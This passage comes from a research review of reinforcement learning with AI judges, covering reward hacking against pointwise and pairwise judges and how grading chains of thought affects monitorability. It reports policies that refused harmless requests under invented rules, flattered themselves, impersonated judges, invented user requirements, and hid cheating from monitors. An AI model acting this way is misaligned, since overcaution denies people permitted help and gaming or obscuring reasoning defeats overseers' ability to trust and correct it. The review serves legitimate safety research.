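| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | High |

Non-reasoning judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. Most of the policies eventually got nearly 9 out of 9 from their training judge while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not prevent it. Agreement before training predicted the outcome poorly, since the 14B judge with written criteria had the highest agreement in the table and still failed.

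With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the policies' gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from a Llama policy trained with the 4B judge. The policy refused harmless requests, cited invented rules against them, and praised its own refusals. The gold-standard judge gave these useless responses high scores, even after Liu and colleagues had revised its instructions several times to warn against such tricks. The reasoning judges may have learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, which would explain why the same tricks worked on both.

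The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower there.

Pairwise judges gave the same result. Liu and colleagues trained two 8B judges to compare responses and used each attempt's win rate within its group as the reward. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 90.0% of pairs, and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge, so they tested only one starting policy, Llama 3.1 8B. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge learned to exploit it, while the one trained with the reasoning judge again earned high gold-standard scores. That second policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's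 creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3.

This policy, too, had learned to manipulate its judges. Its responses contained false signs that the text had ended, repeated self-praise, and requirements that the user had never stated. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine, which made the other response look incomplete. One response in a pairwise prompt can therefore change the standard that the judge applies to the other.

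On a mathematics problem, routing would discourage such a response if another attempt in the group were right, but the response could still win if every attempt were wrong. A short trial might not reveal this, because the scores in these runs rose sharply only after hundreds of steps. Grading the policy with a second, stronger judge might not reveal it either, so someone has to read the winning attempts.

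### Pairwise judging on mathematics, and a critic as a defence

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested pairwise rewards on competition-style mathematics. They trained a policy comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a weaker, frozen judge that did not see the reference answer. In their baseline, the judge read one solution and voted on whether its final answer was right. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant.

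In the pairwise version, the judge read two solutions and chose one, which got a reward of 1 while the other got 0. The policy exploited this judge faster, although Kenton and colleagues had hoped that a correct solution would expose the faults of a wrong one. They suggest that comparisons train a policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, which depended partly on things other than correctness.

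This experiment was preliminary, but it is a serious warning, because efficient learning from preferences is what makes pairwise judging attractive when every attempt fails. Comparisons probably amplify a judge's bad preferences as well as its good ones. The result doesn't contradict *Reasoning Arena*, where pairwise judging beat pointwise scoring, since that judge was far larger than the policy and had the reference answer.

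As their main defence, Kenton and colleagues trained the same policy to act as a critic too. It wrote short critiques arguing that a solution was wrong and earned a reward when the judge agreed. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for training with an answer checker. Part of the stability may come from gentler training, because they also reduced the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. The critic needed a limit of at most 150 words, because without one it learned to persuade the judge almost every time by writing at length.

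They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The policy fooled it faster, but letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the standard judge and a critic. None of this solves the cold-start problem, because if every solution is wrong and the critic convinces the judge each time, the group again provides no signal.

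### Fooling a judge that knows the answer

A policy can exploit even a judge that is given the reference answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen policies on GSM8K with such judges, which scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a safeguard, the policy learned to confuse the judge with unnecessary brackets and formatting tags.

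They compared two forms of regularization, each of which adds a penalty to the training objective. The usual form penalizes drift from the starting policy. Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the gradient, which steers training away from policies whose reward would change sharply if they changed slightly. A policy that relies on a trick that depends on a particular arrangement of brackets is likely to be one of these.

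| Reward | Penalty | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge with reference answer | None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge with reference answer | Drift | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge with reference answer | Gradient | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Answer checker | None | 52.1% | 72.9% |

The gradient penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing and recovered most of the performance achieved with the answer checker. The smaller policy started at 3%, probably in large part because of the answer format, so its later rise may not be an escape from a cold start. Wang's policy of the same size solved 33% of GSM8K problems after brief supervised training.

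Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a wrong strategy if the judge's error is broad rather than sharp. A general preference for long or confident answers might be such an error, because small changes in the policy would hardly affect the reward. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, while a language model chooses discrete tokens.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

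A flaw in the judge can affect training only if the policy happens to write something that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict reward hacking before training. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct, which some judges accept even when they have the reference answer. For each kind they calculated its exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

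exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts with the pattern × judge's acceptance rate.

With 256 attempts per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of attempts and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that appears in only 0.5% of attempts but that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, although the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

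The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote such answers on its own in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of its supervised training examples. They did 36 training runs of 300 steps against seven judges. Three of the runs had no planted patterns, for comparison.

In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a pattern, it began with the one that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified six of these patterns, and the policy's own habits only two. In six further runs with two planted patterns each, exposure correctly predicted the pattern every time. The judge's overall accuracy was again a poor predictor of exploitation. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

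Screening is more useful for choosing a judge than for fixing one. When a rule blocked the pattern that had fooled the judge in an earlier run, the policy found another, only 10 or 20 steps later than it had found the first. One judge, xVerify, accepted almost none of the empty answers, and no policy exploited it.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. It appeared in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with planted patterns, and in none of the 12 runs on easier problems. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. At first, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of attempts on hard problems, which gave each accepted attempt an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easier problems they accepted over 60%, which gave an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. GRPO therefore boosts a rare first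 successful trick as much as a rare first correct solution. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

The method can only screen for patterns the developer already knows. It would miss the fluent wrong solutions that fooled Zhou's and Wang's judges, because no fixed string identifies them. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation, so these experiments don't establish how often such flaws would matter in ordinary training.

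A developer could adapt the test to a pairwise judge by putting empty or boastful answers into groups of genuine failed attempts and counting how many matches they win. An answer that wins more than half its matches would get a positive advantage on average, so training would reinforce it whenever the policy wrote it.

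## What grading the chain of thought does to its value as evidence

A chain of thought is evidence of how a model reached its answer. Developers use other language models, called monitors, to check it for signs of cheating and other misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. A judge that rewards reasoning can help a weak policy learn, but it may also make the chain of thought less reliable as evidence.

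This conflict is worst in a cold start. Suppose the policy's private reasoning on the quiz problem ends with "I can't finish the count, so I'll guess 41." A judge would rank this attempt low. The policy could avoid the low rank by working out the answer or by leaving out the sentence about guessing. It can't work out the answer yet, so training is more likely to remove the sentence, which takes true information out of the reasoning without improving the answer.

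### Private reasoning, the worked solution and the answer

The chain of thought's value as evidence depends on what the judge reads. If the judge reads the private reasoning, training puts direct pressure on the text that monitors use. The judge in *Reasoning Arena* reads only the worked solution, and Raj and colleagues also hid the reasoning from the pairwise judge of their Indic model. With the reasoning hidden, the policy may still learn to write more persuasive solutions, but a monitor can compare them with reasoning that no judge has graded. An answer checker puts no direct pressure on either the reasoning or the solution.

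Even rewarding only the answer doesn't guarantee an honest chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which two models received hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

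Evidence on how answer-based training affects monitorability is mixed. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by OpenAI and university researchers that tested whether models could follow instructions about their own chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. Low control suggests that a model can't easily disguise its reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also increase it. OpenAI also found that better base models and some architectural changes let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and it expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Keeping judges away from the reasoning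 therefore removes only one of several threats to monitorability.

### How pressure on one text reaches another

Because all the tokens of an attempt share one advantage, a judge's preferences can affect private reasoning that it never reads. Suppose half the attempts include a statement in their private reasoning that the answer is a guess. In 80% of these, the worked solution also includes the statement, and no other solutions include it. When only one of two solutions includes it, the judge prefers the one without it 70% of the time. Otherwise, the judge picks at random. Attempts with the statement in their private reasoning then win 42% of their matches on average, and the others win 58%, so training makes the statement rarer in private reasoning.

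The policy can also learn to keep the statement in its private reasoning but omit it from the solution, since attempts that do this also win 58% of their matches. The solution would then be misleading, but the private reasoning would still be evidence. The outcome probably depends on how easily the policy can learn to write differently in the two places.

A developer could apply the judge's advantage only to the tokens of the worked solution. But the judge would then train the policy to explain its answers without directly rewarding the reasoning that produced them, which defeats much of the purpose in a cold start. Habits learned in the worked solution could still spread to the chain of thought, because the same parameters produce both. Redwood Research notes in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that researchers have observed this effect,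 called spillover, when reinforcement learning on a model's outputs changed its chain of thought.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones. A later model could then inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor, even if no judge graded the later model's own chain of thought.

### The case for hiding private reasoning from graders

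In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that training a chain of thought to meet specific criteria, such as not thinking about reward hacking, may improve performance in the short run, but does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*). They advised against strong optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of frontier models until researchers found a way to avoid this drawback. Later that year, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitorability potentially fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

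OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The training guidelines OpenAI proposed in September 2026 include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A judge that compares private reasoning would break this rule, but one that reads only the worked solution should be able to comply.

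The main argument for the rule is that it keeps the monitor independent of the reward. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks honest, a monitor's later finding that the reasoning is honest is weaker evidence, because the policy has been trained to look honest. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may stop detecting reward hacking once its verdicts affect the reward.

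Some developers have broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the chains of thought reached the reward function during training of Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found a similar error in some of its training runs, including the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

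OpenAI concluded that its error had probably done no substantial damage. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the grader's rewards, and a standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that model's monitorability score.

Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but describes a narrow kind of damage that these tests could miss. Suppose the policy mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. That is about 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to change the average reward noticeably. The policy could still learn to stop mentioning this desire without any change in its other reasoning or its monitorability score. Redwood puts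 the probability of such suppression at about 3%.

The results are less reassuring for a judge used in a cold start. The chain of thought barely influenced OpenAI's grader, but a judge of private reasoning is supposed to base its verdict on that reasoning. When every answer in a group is wrong, differences in the reasoning may determine the whole reward.

### Obfuscation without a monitor in the reward

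The opposing argument begins with evidence that leaving the reasoning ungraded does not always protect it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models on three tasks whose rewards had deliberate loopholes:

- In MBPP, a set of programming problems, the reward checked only two tests that the policy could see, so it could write code for those tests instead of solving the problem.
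- In BigMath, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The problems were ones that another model had solved in at most 10% of attempts.
- In Lean4, the policy translated mathematical statements into a formal language, and the reward checked only that the result compiled, even if it no longer meant the same thing.

The policies were Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. A monitor model of the same size read the problem and the chain of thought and decided whether the policy was using the loophole. Some policies received only the task reward, while others also earned a reward when the monitor found no cheating. Anwar and colleagues averaged results over three seeds.

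On BigMath and Lean4, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when its verdict did not affect the reward. The policy wrote reasoning that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. BigMath is the closest of these tasks to a cold start, because correct answers were rare and the loophole always worked. Anwar and colleagues hinted at the loophole in the prompt to encourage the policy to find it, so the experiment does not measure how often policies find loopholes unaided.

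Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward further reduced the monitor's accuracy on all three tasks. On MBPP, cheating declined for about the first 400 steps, then returned in a form the monitor did not recognise. Both sides of the debate can cite these experiments, because obfuscation arose without pressure on the reasoning and direct pressure made it worse.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the final chains of thought for legibility (how easily a person could follow them) and coverage (how completely they explained the answer). Legibility was almost perfect in every condition. The table shows coverage scores from 0 to 4 and includes a third condition, which rewarded informative reasoning.

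| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Adding the monitor to the reward raised coverage considerably on MBPP and BigMath, but the monitor became less accurate. The reasoning looked more complete but was less useful for detecting cheating, so a judge that rewards clear and thorough explanations could prefer the more misleading text.

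Convincing reasoning can also mislead a monitor that has other evidence. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's report does not give the number of records or explain the difference, so the result may not apply to other settings.

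### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues counter obfuscation with a reward based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For attempt i, with chain of thought z_i and output o_i, the basic quantity is

I_i = log P(o_i given z_i) − log (average of P(o_i given z_k) over the group).

The policy assigns all these probabilities, which also depend on the problem. Suppose an output in a group of four has probability 0.9 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so I_i is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the output is equally likely after all four chains of thought, I_i is 0. Training adjusts I_i for the output's length, scales it, caps it and adds it to the other rewards.

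With this addition, the policy stopped cheating on MBPP and never started on BigMath, even though the monitor still affected its reward. On Lean4, cheating became less common but did not disappear. The monitor's final accuracy on MBPP and BigMath was close to its accuracy with a reward that used the true labels for cheating. The new reward doesn't need a judge or labels, so it avoids training the reasoning to satisfy a particular reader.

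A policy could also raise this reward by copying its answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested for this by training the larger gpt-oss-120b on science questions, with and without prompts that described the reward. They conclude that deliberate gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference. But with one of the prompts, the share of chains of thought containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and the mutual-information estimate was about a quarter higher. Some of this copying may not have been deliberate, but the result suggests that the estimate can rise even when the reasoning doesn't improve.

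The reward also cannot replace a judge in a cold start. It can differ between attempts in a group where every answer is wrong, but the differences need not reflect progress. A chain of thought that ends in a guess of 41 could get the same reward as one that reaches 36 by nearly sound reasoning, if each makes its own answer predictable.

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a judge to reward agreement between the reasoning and the answer. They gave models problems with and without an intervention, such as a suggested answer or pressure to deceive, and defined a target outcome that each intervention might cause. A frozen 122-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each attempt in two separate calls. In one, it read only the answer and decided whether the target outcome had occurred. In the other, it read only the chain of thought and decided whether the text cited the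 intervention as a reason for choosing the target.

| Answer reaches the target | Reasoning cites the intervention and commits to the target | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

Fu, Li and colleagues trained models on these rewards with GRPO and also tested two methods that trained a model on guidance from a copy of itself.

The evaluation used an extended version of a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A model sometimes gives the target answer without any intervention, so a monitor's overall detection rate doesn't show how often it detects a real influence. Suppose the target answer occurs in 20% of attempts without a hint and 80% with one. At least three quarters of the target answers given with the hint must then be due to it. If the monitor flags 60% of those target answers, it catches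 between 47% and 80% of those the hint caused. The lower figure assumes that as many detections as possible fell on answers the model would have given anyway, and the upper figure assumes that none did.

The next table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning. Each score is the upper figure multiplied by the monitor's accuracy on attempts in which the intervention was present but the target did not occur. The maximum score is 100.

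| Trained model | Qwen3-32B as monitor | Llama 3.3 70B as monitor | gpt-oss-120b as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.1 → 71.9 | 60.4 → 65.4 | 75.9 → 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 → 70.9 | 59.5 → 65.3 | 73.5 → 74.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, 24B | 43.3 → 63.7 | 48.1 → 57.3 | 45.8 → 76.3 |

The scores also rose by 0.1 to 25 points in all nine cases with the lower figure. None of these three monitors had supplied the rewards, so the policies had not just learned to satisfy one judge. Results varied between tasks, though, and some scores fell considerably. Each method had only one training seed.

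In one example, the task was to advertise a privacy app that secretly collects user data. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model wrote that it must refuse to deceive users, then promoted the app as private anyway. After training, its answer was still deceptive, but its reasoning was more informative because the model cited the pressure to increase downloads as its reason for promoting the app this way.

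The reward may even encourage deceptive answers that state their motive. Such an answer gets +4 while an honest one gets 0, so training favours the deceptive answer in any group that contains both. A developer who used this reward more widely would have to make sure that disclosure did not score higher than good behaviour.

The study by Fu, Li and colleagues is good evidence that grading the chain of thought can make it more informative when the reward depends on whether the text matches the behaviour. An ordinary pairwise judge instead picks the better reasoning, which gives the policy an incentive to omit anything that makes its reasoning look worse. The researchers do not claim that the reasoning became more faithful, meaning a more accurate account of what produced the answer, and they did not test models instructed to conceal their reasons.

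### Would a brief period of judging do lasting harm?

A developer might accept some loss of monitorability during a cold start if monitorability recovered once the answer checker took over. None of these studies measured whether it does. A direct test would train a policy with a judge that reads its private reasoning until the policy begins to succeed, then switch to the checker alone. Monitorability would be measured before the judging starts, at the switch, and long afterwards. The test would also need a comparison run in which the judge reads only the worked solutions.

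Cheating on MBPP declined for 400 steps, but this does not establish a safe period. Anwar and colleagues did not remove the monitor at that point to see what would happen, and on the other two tasks the monitor's reward sped up obfuscation that was already developing.

Even a short phase of judging the reasoning could put a lot of pressure on it. Redwood Research estimates that the effect on the chain of thought is proportional to the number of attempts times the share of the variation in reward that comes from the reasoning. By this estimate, 100 steps of 256 attempts each, with rewards that depend entirely on the reasoning, would have about the same effect as 256 million attempts in which that share is one ten-thousandth. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this rule, but no experiment has confirmed it for a cold start.

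Switching to the answer checker would stop the direct pressure on the chain of thought, but the policy might not go back to stating that an answer is a guess, because the checker doesn't reward such statements. If they have become very rare, most groups will contain none, so even a later reward for honesty would have few examples to reinforce, the same cold-start problem that occurs when correct answers are rare.

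Targeted training may repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applied a mutual-information reward to models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in three ways, including through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in every case. This makes permanent harm less likely, but the recovery may not have been complete, and it took an extra training stage designed for the purpose.

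Hu and colleagues try to isolate unwanted learning during training. When a monitor detects cheating, their method confines the resulting update to a set of parameters that they remove after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including some that the monitors could not detect, while the models still learned the intended task. The method would be harder to apply to a cold-start judge, because the same updates may teach both useful reasoning and a more pleasing way of presenting it. Removing those updates could also remove the progress the judge was meant to provide.
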